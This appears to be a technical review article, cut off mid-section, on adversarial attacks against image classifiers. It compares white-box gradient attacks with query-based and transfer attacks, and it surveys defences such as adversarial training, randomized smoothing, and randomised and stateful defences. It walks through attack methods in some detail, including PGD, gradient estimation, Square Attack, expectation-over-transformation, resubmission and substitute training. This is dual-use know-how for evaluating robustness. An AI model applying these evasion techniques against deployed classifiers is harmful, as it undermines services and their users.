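# Do defences against white-box attacks also stop black-box attacks, and why did defences against query attacks come late?

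## What white-box and black-box attackers can see and do

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction, or label, is the class with the highest score. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too slight for a person to notice can change the prediction to a wrong class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly labels an image "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after small changes to the pixel values. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. An attack is a procedure for finding one.

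White-box and black-box attackers differ mostly in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and can compute with them. A black-box attacker doesn't have them and usually works by sending the model images and reading its answers, as any customer of an online image-recognition service can. Researchers designed most defences to stop white-box attacks, and *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) still described defences made specially for black-box attacks as little studied. Whether a defence against white-box attacks also stops black-box attacks depends on what each attacker can see and compute.

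### Following the gradient

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it needs one particular wrong answer. In both cases the change to the image must stay within a *perturbation budget* ε, usually a limit on a norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no pixel value may change by more than ε; an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes. The usual benchmark budget is 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. Qin and colleagues allowed 0.05, nearly 13/255, so their success rates are not directly comparable with rates at 4/255.

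Attackers need a number that falls as they get closer to success. The usual choice is the *margin loss*

$$f(x) = M_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} M_j(x),$$

where $M_j(x)$ is the score for class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class. It is positive while the classifier is right, and an untargeted attack has succeeded once it drops below zero.

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of $f$, the list of rates at which the margin changes as each pixel value changes. The standard way to use it is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as the strongest attack available to someone with gradients. One step under an ℓ∞ budget is

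$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\big).$$

The attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount η, in whichever direction lowers the margin. The projection then clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. (Mądry and colleagues write the step with a training loss that the attacker raises instead of a margin, but it works the same way.) The attacker repeats this, perhaps 20 or 100 times, often from several random starting points.

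A toy classifier with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, illustrates the white-box attack. Suppose the margin is $f = 2a + b - 1$ and the image is $(0.6, 0.3)$, so $f = 0.5$ and the classifier is right. The attacker reads the gradient $(2, 1)$ from the formula. Both entries are positive, so the attacker lowers both pixels, each by the full budget of 0.2, in one step. The image becomes $(0.4, 0.1)$, where $f = -0.1$ and the classifier is wrong.

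### What comes back from a black box

"White-box" has a fairly settled meaning, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives as full access to the network, but the meaning of "black-box" differs between papers. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) noted that the term may vary with the attacker's capability, and they used "no-box" for an attacker who cannot send even one query. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) defined black-box access as query access. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) include attackers who never query the target, though they acknowledge a survey that puts these attackers in a separate category. The wider usage is more convenient for questions about defences because it covers every attacker who lacks the target's exact gradients.

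An attacker who does not query the target needs a substitute model. In a *transfer attack*, they train or download one, run an ordinary white-box attack on it, and submit the result to the target. This works because adversarial examples for one network often fool another network that does the same task. Ilyas and colleagues point out that it fails more often when the attacker wants one specific wrong class.

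*Query attacks* build the adversarial example from the target's outputs. The attacker receives class scores in a *score-based* attack and only the predicted label in a *decision-based* attack. Real services fall in between. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote, Google's Cloud Vision service returned confidence scores for only some of the top classes, and Google Photos attached labels without scores. Each query also takes time or costs money, so attackers have a *query budget*, the number of queries they may make for one input. At the time, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least 2.40 dollars per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about 2,400 dollars.

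Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet network under three levels of feedback. When the attacker could see all class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million. Hiding the scores therefore increased the median number of queries by a factor of more than two hundred but did not make the attack impossible.

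Tiny changes to the original image leave its label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell which changes help. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues therefore starts from an image that the model already gets wrong; random pixels usually work. At each step it tries a random sideways move followed by a small move towards the original, and it keeps the new image only if the model still gets it wrong. It ends up close to the original, near the boundary between right and wrong answers. On a ResNet-50 network, its median squared perturbation per pixel value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, remarkably close to the $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ of the best of three gradient attacks, given that it sees only one label per query.

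### Two engines for score-based attacks

Most score-based attacks either estimate the gradient or search at random. In the toy example, the attacker does not know the formula but can query the margin at any point. The margin is 0.5 at $(0.6, 0.3)$. It rises to 0.52 if $a$ increases by 0.01, or to 0.51 if $b$ increases by 0.01 instead. Dividing each change by 0.01 gives the gradient $(2, 1)$, so the attacker needs only two extra queries to recover what the white-box attacker read off the parameters. The same step of 0.2 against the signs of the gradient then gives $f = -0.1$.

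Real images require many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 3,073 queries, counting the base point. Chen and colleagues, whose method queries on both sides of every value, calculated that a single gradient of an ImageNet network with 268,203 inputs would take 536,406 queries. To avoid this, they updated a few coordinates at a time and picked the important pixels first.

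Later attackers mostly sample random directions instead. The basic estimator, in the notation of Qin and colleagues, is

$$g(x) = \frac{f(x + \mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction and μ a small probe length. Each estimate points along $u$ or directly against it, so a single one is a poor guess, but the errors cancel on average. In the toy example, probing along $(1, 1)$ gives the estimate $(3, 3)$ and probing along $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, -1)$; their mean is $(2, 1)$, the true gradient. (The published attacks draw $u$ from a Gaussian distribution, and for a curved function the average is the gradient of a slightly blurred version of $f$.) Ilyas and colleagues used pairs of queries at $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$, averaged over many directions, and fed the sign of the result into PGD. If each gradient costs $N$ queries, a budget of $L$ queries buys $L/N$ steps. The estimate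 only has to be good enough to lower the margin, which is why a few dozen directions can do the job of thousands of coordinates.

In random search, the attacker proposes a change without using the gradient, asks for the new margin and keeps the change if the margin fell. In the toy example, raising $a$ to 0.8 gives a margin of 0.9, so the attacker discards that change. Lowering $a$ to 0.4 gives 0.1, so the attacker keeps it. Lowering $b$ to 0.1 as well gives −0.1, and the attack succeeds after three proposals.

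The best-known attack of this kind is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). Its ℓ∞ version first lays thin vertical stripes of +ε or −ε over the image. It then repeatedly picks a randomly placed square patch and proposes new values for it, again at the limit of the budget in each colour channel. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, like the step sizes in a gradient method. The design suits convolutional networks, whose filters process small square neighbourhoods. Because Square Attack never computes or estimates a gradient, it also avoids *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

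Both methods rely on small differences between two answers, such as the 0.02 or 0.01 in the toy example. A defender who blurs or falsifies these differences can disrupt both methods without changing the answers to the many ordinary queries where the top score is well ahead.

### Training on attacks

The main defence against white-box attackers changes the model itself. *Adversarial training* means training on adversarial examples that the trainer generates along the way. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

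$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the parameters, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the training loss, which is high when the model gives the right class a low probability. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, on the attacked images instead of the originals. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, updates the parameters to classify the results correctly, and moves on to the next batch, where the attack has to start afresh against a slightly different model.

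Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per image, as Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, takes roughly eight passes through the network where ordinary training takes one. It also lowers *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on ordinary images. Their adversarially trained network reached 87.3%, while their wide architecture reached 95.2% with normal training. Under 20 steps of white-box PGD, the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of images correctly. The protection also depends on the budget used in training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply once the attacker slightly exceeded that budget.

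### Attackers who know the defence

An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers, asks them to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An attacker can know this without knowing the model's parameters. For example, a customer of an image service may have read the paper describing its defence but still see only the model's scores. Adaptive black-box attacks like this have had much less attention, and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) still described them as largely underexplored.

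*Expectation over transformation* (EOT) is the adaptive technique that matters most for query attacks. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for physical objects, whose adversarial patterns stopped working when the camera changed angle. EOT optimises the average result over many random transformations instead of the result for one fixed view. The same averaging works against a randomised defence. A white-box attacker averages gradients over the defence's random choices, while a query attacker sends the same input many times and averages the answers.

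Suppose the owner of the toy classifier adds Gaussian noise of size 0.02 to each pixel of every incoming query. The returned margin now varies with a standard deviation of about 0.045 (0.02 times √5), which hides the differences of 0.02 and 0.01 that the attacker was looking for. Averaging $M$ answers divides the standard deviation by √M, so with 100 repeats per point it falls to about 0.0045 and the attacker usually gets the signs of the gradient right. The gradient that took three queries now takes 300. EOT therefore uses more queries to gain precision, and whether a random defence holds may depend on whether the attacker can make enough of them. An evaluation that lets the attacker average but keeps the query budget fixed measures something different from one that scales the budget with the number of repeats, and Qin and colleagues ran both.

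### Robust accuracy and failure rate

Papers on white-box attacks mostly report *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. Papers on query attacks tend to report the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its budgets, or its complement, the *attack failure rate*. It is tempting to read a failure rate as a robust accuracy. The denominators differ, though. In the definitions of Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, accuracy under attack counts all test images, and the success rate of an untargeted attack counts only those that the model got right beforehand. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates the two measures in the same way. If the attacker leaves already misclassified images alone,

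$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{attack failure rate}.$$

The two agree only for a model with perfect clean accuracy, as Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, also remark.

Ranking defences by attack failure rate can give a different order from ranking them by robust accuracy. Qin and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences against SimBA, a score-based search attack. The attack failed on 65.1% of images against an adversarially trained model and on 61.2% against a normal model with random noise added to its inputs. The models' clean accuracies were 61.6% and 73.0%, so multiplying gives robust accuracies of about 40% and 45%, which puts the noise defence ahead. This calculation assumes that the failure rates cover only images the model classified correctly before the attack. They almost certainly do, because one model has a failure rate of 95.3%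 but a clean accuracy of only 58.15%, and the share of all images that it still classifies correctly under attack could not be that high. Qin and colleagues also confuse the two measures when they claim that noise improves the "robust accuracy" of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by up to 23.1% against Square Attack. That number is the gap between failure rates of 49.9% and 73.0%. Robust accuracy rises from about 45% to 64%, a gain of 19 points, which is still large.

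Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the accuracy under the best possible attack, because the attacks researchers run may miss some adversarial examples. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tightened the bound with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks in which an image counts as lost if any one of them succeeds. One of the four, Square Attack, is a query attack, so the standard test for white-box robustness already includes one. Results for query attacks also depend on the query budget. A failure rate measured at 10,000 queries may not hold at 20,000, which is why Dong and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against the number of queries.

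### Cases near the border

An attacker who has the training data but not the parameters is a black-box attacker by the definitions above, since the exact gradients are out of reach. Such an attacker would naturally train a copy of the model and transfer adversarial examples from it. Djilani and colleagues would allow the label "gray-box" here. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this partial knowledge helps against their CIFAR-10 model. Seven steps of white-box PGD left 50.0% of images correctly classified. The same attack computed on an independently trained copy, also adversarially trained, left 64.2%. With an ordinarily trained copy, accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% on clean images. In this test, the data helped the attacker much only when the copy was trained with the same defence. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained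 in the same way, and Djilani and colleagues found that robust substitutes raised success rates by 6.49 percentage points on average.

The other awkward case is a private model that its owner made by fine-tuning a public one, training the published parameters a little further on private data. The attacker then has parameters that are nearly right. Strictly this is still a transfer attack, with the public model as the substitute, and how much that helps depends on what fine-tuning changed. Say the public margin is $2a + b - 1$, as before, and the private one is $1.8a + 1.3b - 1$. The step computed on the public model takes the private margin from 0.47 to −0.15, so the attack succeeds without any queries. If fine-tuning had instead produced $2a - b - 0.4$, the same step would only lower the margin from 0.5 to 0.3, because lowering $b$ now raises the margin. The attacker could discover this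 mistake with a few queries. Some attacks do combine substitutes with queries. BASES, for example, uses the target's answers to reweight a set of substitute models. The owner of a fine-tuned model would be wise to assume something close to a white-box attacker, at least until tests using attacks computed on the public model show otherwise.

Lastly, "black-box defence" sometimes means that the defender can only query the model. A company that rents a model from someone else, for example, may want to protect it but be unable to retrain it. Fu and colleagues describe defences that remain possible in this case, which add a module to alter either the inputs before they reach the model or the scores it returns. Such a module may well be aimed at query attackers, but working with limited access to the model is a different problem from stopping an attacker who can only query it.

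## Why white-box robustness should carry over, premise by premise

The usual reason for testing a defence only against white-box attackers is that black-box attackers can do less. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". Cryptologists reason the same way, as Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, point out, but they go on to say that the principle does not always hold in machine learning. Both papers have a point, because the argument needs four premises:

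1. A white-box attacker can do whatever a query attacker can, since they can query their own copy of the model.
2. Both attackers want the same error, within the same perturbation budget.
3. The system that the researchers tested is the system that the owner deployed.
4. The attack in the white-box test came close to the strongest possible attack.

The first premise covers everything an attacker could do with the parameters, not only following gradients. If the gradients are useless, the attacker can run Square Attack on their own copy, with no fees and no query limit. When Mahmood and colleagues object that a defence can stop white-box attacks and still fall to black-box ones, they mean white-box attacks that use gradients. In that situation the tester has used too weak an attack, so the fourth premise fails, not the first. The first premise does require the white-box attacker to have the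 training data, because some black-box attackers have it.

The second premise fails easily when papers use different norms. A white-box test with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is at most 8/255, or about 0.03, because no pixel value can then change by more than that. Longer perturbations may fall outside that budget, and Qin and colleagues gave their ℓ2 attackers a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, about thirty times as much. The attacker's goal also matters, because a model that resists targeted attacks may still fail against an attacker who accepts any wrong class.

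### True and measured robust accuracy

Let $A_W$ be a model's true robust accuracy against white-box attackers and $A_Q$ its true robust accuracy against query attackers. Hats mark the values that researchers measure with particular attacks. Then

$$A_W \le A_Q, \qquad A_W \le \hat{A}_W, \qquad A_Q \le \hat{A}_Q.$$

The first inequality follows from premises 1 to 3. The other two restate the earlier point that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Nothing here puts the two measured values in order, and a high $\hat{A}_W$ alone says nothing about $A_Q$. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. In terms of accuracy, the gap is $\hat{A}_W - A_W$, and

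$$A_Q \ge \hat{A}_W - (\hat{A}_W - A_W).$$

The measured white-box value is therefore a useful guide to query attacks only if the gap is small, which is what premise 4 asserts.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images correctly before any attack, and 500 of them are truly robust, meaning they have no adversarial example within the budget. The white-box attack breaks 450 images and the query attack breaks 300, so measured robustness is 55% against the first and 70% against the second. The measured white-box value is five points above the true value of 50%, so expecting the model to keep roughly 55% of its images against query attackers would not be far wrong. Real results can look like this. Djilani and colleagues found that BASES, which combines substitute models with queries, succeeded 81.1% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.8% against a robust one.

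Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 images are truly robust. The white-box attack breaks 400 and the query attack breaks 800, so measured robust accuracy is 60% and 20% respectively. The inequality still holds for the true values, since true white-box robust accuracy is 5%. The white-box attacker could have run the same query attack on their own copy and broken the same 800 images, so the weaker attacker's better result shows that the white-box test was weak. If the tester counts an image as lost when either attack breaks it, measured robust accuracy falls to between 5% and 20%, depending on how much the two sets of broken images overlap.

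For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends running gradient-free attacks as a check and looking for individual images that only they can break. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest supplementing white-box attacks with Square Attack on models with masked gradients. A defence can look much more robust than it is. Using stronger attacks, Uesato and colleagues cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up its inputs, from 75% to under 10%.

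Checking every possible perturbation would give the true value, but there are far too many to check. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about $10^{3780}$ images. One successful attack can show that premise 4 was false, but a better attack may still exist however many have failed.

### Certified robustness

A proof of robustness makes premise 4 unnecessary. A classifier is *certifiably robust* at an image if someone can prove that its prediction stays the same everywhere within a stated distance. The share of test images with a correct and certified prediction is a lower bound on $A_W$ and therefore on $A_Q$, and it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

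Exact proof methods have trouble with large networks. *Randomized smoothing* avoids the difficulty by building a new classifier whose behaviour is easier to prove things about. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and define

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

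In words, $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often for copies of the image with Gaussian noise of size σ. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$, and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, then the prediction of $g$ cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. With 0.99 and 0.01, it rises to 0.58.

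The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When the attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$ too. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and $f$ labels the shared copies as it did before. Cohen and colleagues show that, starting from a share $p_A$ of correct votes, the $f$ that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of correct votes falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found $\delta$, so the result covers white-box, query and transfer attacks alike.

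On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0 they certified only 12%, and that model's clean accuracy was 44%. Qin and colleagues allowed their query attackers ℓ2 perturbations of up to 5 on ImageNet, well beyond these radii, so premise 2 still matters.

So does premise 3, because nobody can compute $g$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image, had at most a 0.1% chance of error, and took 110 seconds on ImageNet. For everyday predictions, the classifier took the majority vote over 100 copies and abstained when the vote was too close. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly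 tied.

Qin and colleagues object that the majority vote adds a lot of computation to inference and even helps query attackers to estimate gradients more accurately. They are clearly right about the computation, since a vote of 100 multiplies it by about 100 for every customer. Whether the vote helps attackers depends on what the service returns. In the toy example of the previous section, an attacker needed 100 repeats per point to average away the owner's noise. If the owner averages 100 noisy copies and returns the resulting score, the attacker gets the same precision from a single query. If the service returns only the winning class, the attacker learns much less. In both cases, less noisy answers cannot help anyone find an adversarial example inside a certified radius, so the objection matters for the images without a certificate, which were just over half at a radius of 0.5. Qin and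 colleagues also object to the lost accuracy. A ResNet-50 with their own noise, added once per query, had 73.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the smoothed ResNet-50 with 100 copies reached 65%.

### The premises under a randomised defence

A randomised defence makes each premise harder to check. The white-box attacker in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* knows the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves. If the system draws fresh noise for every query, this attacker is at no disadvantage to a query attacker, who can't predict the next draw either. But if the owner draws a secret once and keeps using it, a query attacker may learn about it from the live system, while a white-box attacker who works only offline cannot. Premise 1 then holds only if the white-box attacker can query the live system too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*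 accepts fresh randomness as a legitimate secret but rejects secrets that queries can extract, such as one fixed vector added to every output.

Premise 3 runs into trouble when the test allows one submission and the deployed system allows many. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who simply resubmits the same input until the answer is wrong. If the classifier is right with probability $p$ each time, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.99$, that is 99% for one submission and about 37% for a hundred. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking. A deterministic version of the same classifier gives the same answer every time, so persistence gains nothing against it. (The deterministic version is at least as robust on average over images. On a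 particular image it may be stuck with an unlucky draw.)

They tested this on randomized smoothing without using adversarial perturbations. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split the results into groups and took the most common class in each group as one prediction. Even with groups of 100, the randomised classifier was less robust to repeated submission than the version with fixed noise. Cohen and colleagues' rule of abstaining on close votes would probably prevent many of these errors but lead to more refusals. These results don't contradict $A_W \le A_Q$, because a white-box attacker can also resubmit, and the inequality holds when both attackers have the same number of tries.

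Premise 4 is especially doubtful for randomised defences, because a gradient from a single random draw may point the wrong way. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against treating five common signs of obfuscated gradients as a conclusive test, since a defence can show none of them and still appear robust because of bad gradients. Query attacks are also a poor cross-check for randomised defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* noted in 2019 that, among models that made gradient-free attacks fail, randomised ones were the most common.

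Lucas and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed and attacking the resulting deterministic defence. For randomized smoothing, robust accuracy under PGD was the same with and without fixed noise once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. For DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. It rose to 83% when the system alternated between two patterns and returned to 88% with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point gap could mean that randomness gives some protection. It seems at least as likely that the attack was too weak, because an attacker could average over three known patterns with little extra compute.

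### The premises under a stateful defence

A stateful defence stores past queries and compares each new one with them, and it may refuse to answer when several look alike. Premise 1 easily holds for this kind of defence, because the white-box attacker can run the detector on their own machine and wipe its memory at any time, and the owner sees none of those queries.

The other premises need more care, because the system's response now depends on earlier queries as well as the image. The same picture may get a label as the first query and a refusal as the thousandth, so a single robust accuracy has no meaning until the tester fixes the query history and decides whether a refusal counts as an error. Researchers who test only the bare classifier are testing a different system from the deployed one. This mismatch doesn't weaken the argument as long as the detector only refuses queries, since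 a refusal never gives the attacker a wrong label.

Premise 4 is easy to satisfy if the classifier behind the detector is ordinary. PGD breaks nearly every image, so $A_W$ is close to zero, and so is the accuracy measured in the white-box test. The inequality then implies only that robust accuracy against query attackers is at least about zero. Researchers have to attack the detector with queries to find out whether it works.

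### Why the reverse fails

Success against query attackers does not carry over to white-box attackers. A defence can make queries less informative, or detect suspicious sequences of them, without removing any adversarial examples, so an attacker who computes one offline needs only a single submission.

In the toy example, the owner's noise meant that a query attacker needed a hundred times as many queries to estimate each gradient. The noise does almost nothing against the adversarial example that the white-box attacker computed from the formula, which the noisy classifier still gets wrong about 99% of the time. A stateful defence does no better, because it works by comparing each query with earlier ones, and the white-box attacker sends only one.

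A transfer attack can also end in a single submission, and it doesn't require the target's parameters. In the version that Mahmood and colleagues call "pure", the attacker trains the substitute on the original data and labels and never queries the target while preparing the attack. How often this works depends on how similar the two models are, but limits on queries don't affect it. Qin and colleagues exclude such attacks from their evaluation because, they say, real attackers rarely have the training set. That is a reasonable limit on what they claim for their defence, but an owner who trained on a public dataset can't assume that attackers lack the data.

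### How many queries an attack must need

Query limits may nonetheless protect against attackers who have no other way to attack. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box attackers as two ends of a scale measured in queries. They define *query complexity* as the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker reach at least half of the largest possible white-box error, with probability at least 0.99 over the choice of training set. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or the random choices made in training. This secrecy is essential because, if the algorithm is deterministic, an attacker who knows the training set can rebuild the classifier without any queries.

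The main lower bound comes from counting. The attacker must settle on a plan, a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a share $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the number of plans the attacker chooses between, so an attacker who wants to succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ needs at least

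$$\log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

queries. If $s$ is one in a million, 99% reliability takes at least 20 queries. The logarithm makes large guarantees hard to obtain: to force 10,000 queries, $s$ would have to be about $2^{-10000}$.

For some classifiers, the lower bound on the number of queries is large. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary in one place reveals little about its boundary elsewhere. Głuch and Urbanke prove that when the data lie on two parallel line segments, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to cause nearly as much error in this classifier as a white-box attacker could. Attacking a straight-line classifier for the same data would take only a fixed number of queries, because two binary searches locate the line. For networks with squaring activations that separate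 two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, they argue for a lower bound proportional to $d$, though part of the argument rests on conjectures.

These results do not cover the convolutional networks in the earlier examples, and the more general bounds are weak at realistic sizes. Under certain conditions on the learning algorithm, higher clean accuracy guarantees a higher query complexity, but with 1% clean error the guarantee is only about five queries, even if every image has an adversarial example. Głuch and Urbanke also describe a randomised defence that works on top of any classifier and at most doubles its clean error. With this defence, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to $\epsilon/(\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon')$, where $\epsilon$ is the distance between the classes and $\epsilon'$ is the attacker's budget. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so, ignoring constant factors,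 a guarantee of ten queries would hold only for perturbations smaller than about 1/550 of the distance between the classes.

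## Gradient masking, when white-box robustness is only apparent

The worst-case argument assumes that the white-box attack in the test is close to the strongest possible attack. Gradient masking is the best-known way for that assumption to fail. It raises measured robust accuracy without changing true robust accuracy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, applied the term to defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Such a defence may have no effect on an attacker who doesn't need the target's gradients.

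### How a gradient becomes useless

The toy classifier from the first section has the margin $f = 2a + b - 1$. The input image is $(0.6, 0.3)$, and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 reaches the adversarial example $(0.4, 0.1)$ in one step. The owner can make three small changes that hide this step from a gradient attack.

One way to mask the gradient is to saturate the output. Suppose the classifier reports the probability of the correct class as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-kf})$. With $k = 1$, $p$ is about 0.62 at the original image. With $k = 100$, it differs from 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. A training loss computed from this $p$ then has a gradient of exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started. A competent white-box attacker avoids this by differentiating $f$ instead of $p$. The boundary between right and wrong answers is still at $f = 0$, so $(0.4,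 0.1)$ still fools the classifier. Decision-based attackers are unaffected because they follow that boundary using labels alone, and so are transfer attackers, who take gradients from a substitute. Score-based attackers may have trouble, because a probe of 0.01 leaves $p$ at 1. But a larger change, such as lowering $a$ to 0.4, brings $p$ to about 0.99995, and an attacker who sees enough digits can tell that this was progress.

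The owner could instead insert a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding both pixels to the nearest 0.1 before computing the margin. The output is then constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Query attackers who probe with steps of 0.01 also see no change, but with steps of 0.1 they recover the gradient $(2, 1)$ as before. Random search with changes as large as the budget allows, as in Square Attack, still works. White-box attackers can use *backward pass differentiable approximation*, in which they apply the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient.

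With a randomised defence, the gradient exists but changes from one query to the next. Suppose the owner keeps two classifiers, with margins $5a - 2b - 1.9$ and $-a + 4b - 0.1$, and picks one at random for each query. Both margins are 0.5 at the original image, and their average is the earlier $2a + b - 1$. An attacker who takes one gradient from the first classifier lowers $a$ and raises $b$, which gives $(0.4, 0.5)$. This fools the first classifier, but the second still classifies it correctly with a margin of 1.5. The attack therefore fails half the time, although averaging the two gradients would have led the attacker to $(0.4, 0.1)$, which fools both.

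Query attackers are worse off here than under rounding. If they raise $a$ by 0.01, they see a margin of either 0.55 or 0.49, depending on the draw, so they too have to average over draws. Transfer attackers don't, because a substitute trained on ordinary data has one fixed gradient. If the substitute resembles the average of the owner's two classifiers, the example computed on it will fool both.

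### Defensive distillation and the substitute attack

*Defensive distillation* is an early defence that relied on saturation. The owner trains a network, records the class probabilities it assigns to the training images, and trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the labels. During training, both networks divide their scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities. The owner removes this division when deploying the second network, so its scores are roughly $T$ times too large, as with $k$ in the toy example.

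*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the method mitigated two gradient attacks. One was the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which is a single PGD step of the full size ε. The other was an iterative attack based on the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel.

Papernot and colleagues approached distilled networks from outside. Their attacker sees only labels and has no large training set, so they devised a way to train a substitute from very little. The attacker sends a small set of images $S_0$ to the target $O$ and trains a substitute $F$ on the labels that come back. The next set is

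$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla F_{O(x)}(x)) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho,$$

where $F_{O(x)}$ is the substitute's score for the label that the target gave to $x$. In words, the attacker shifts each image in a direction in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, asks the target to label the shifted copies, and retrains. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds.

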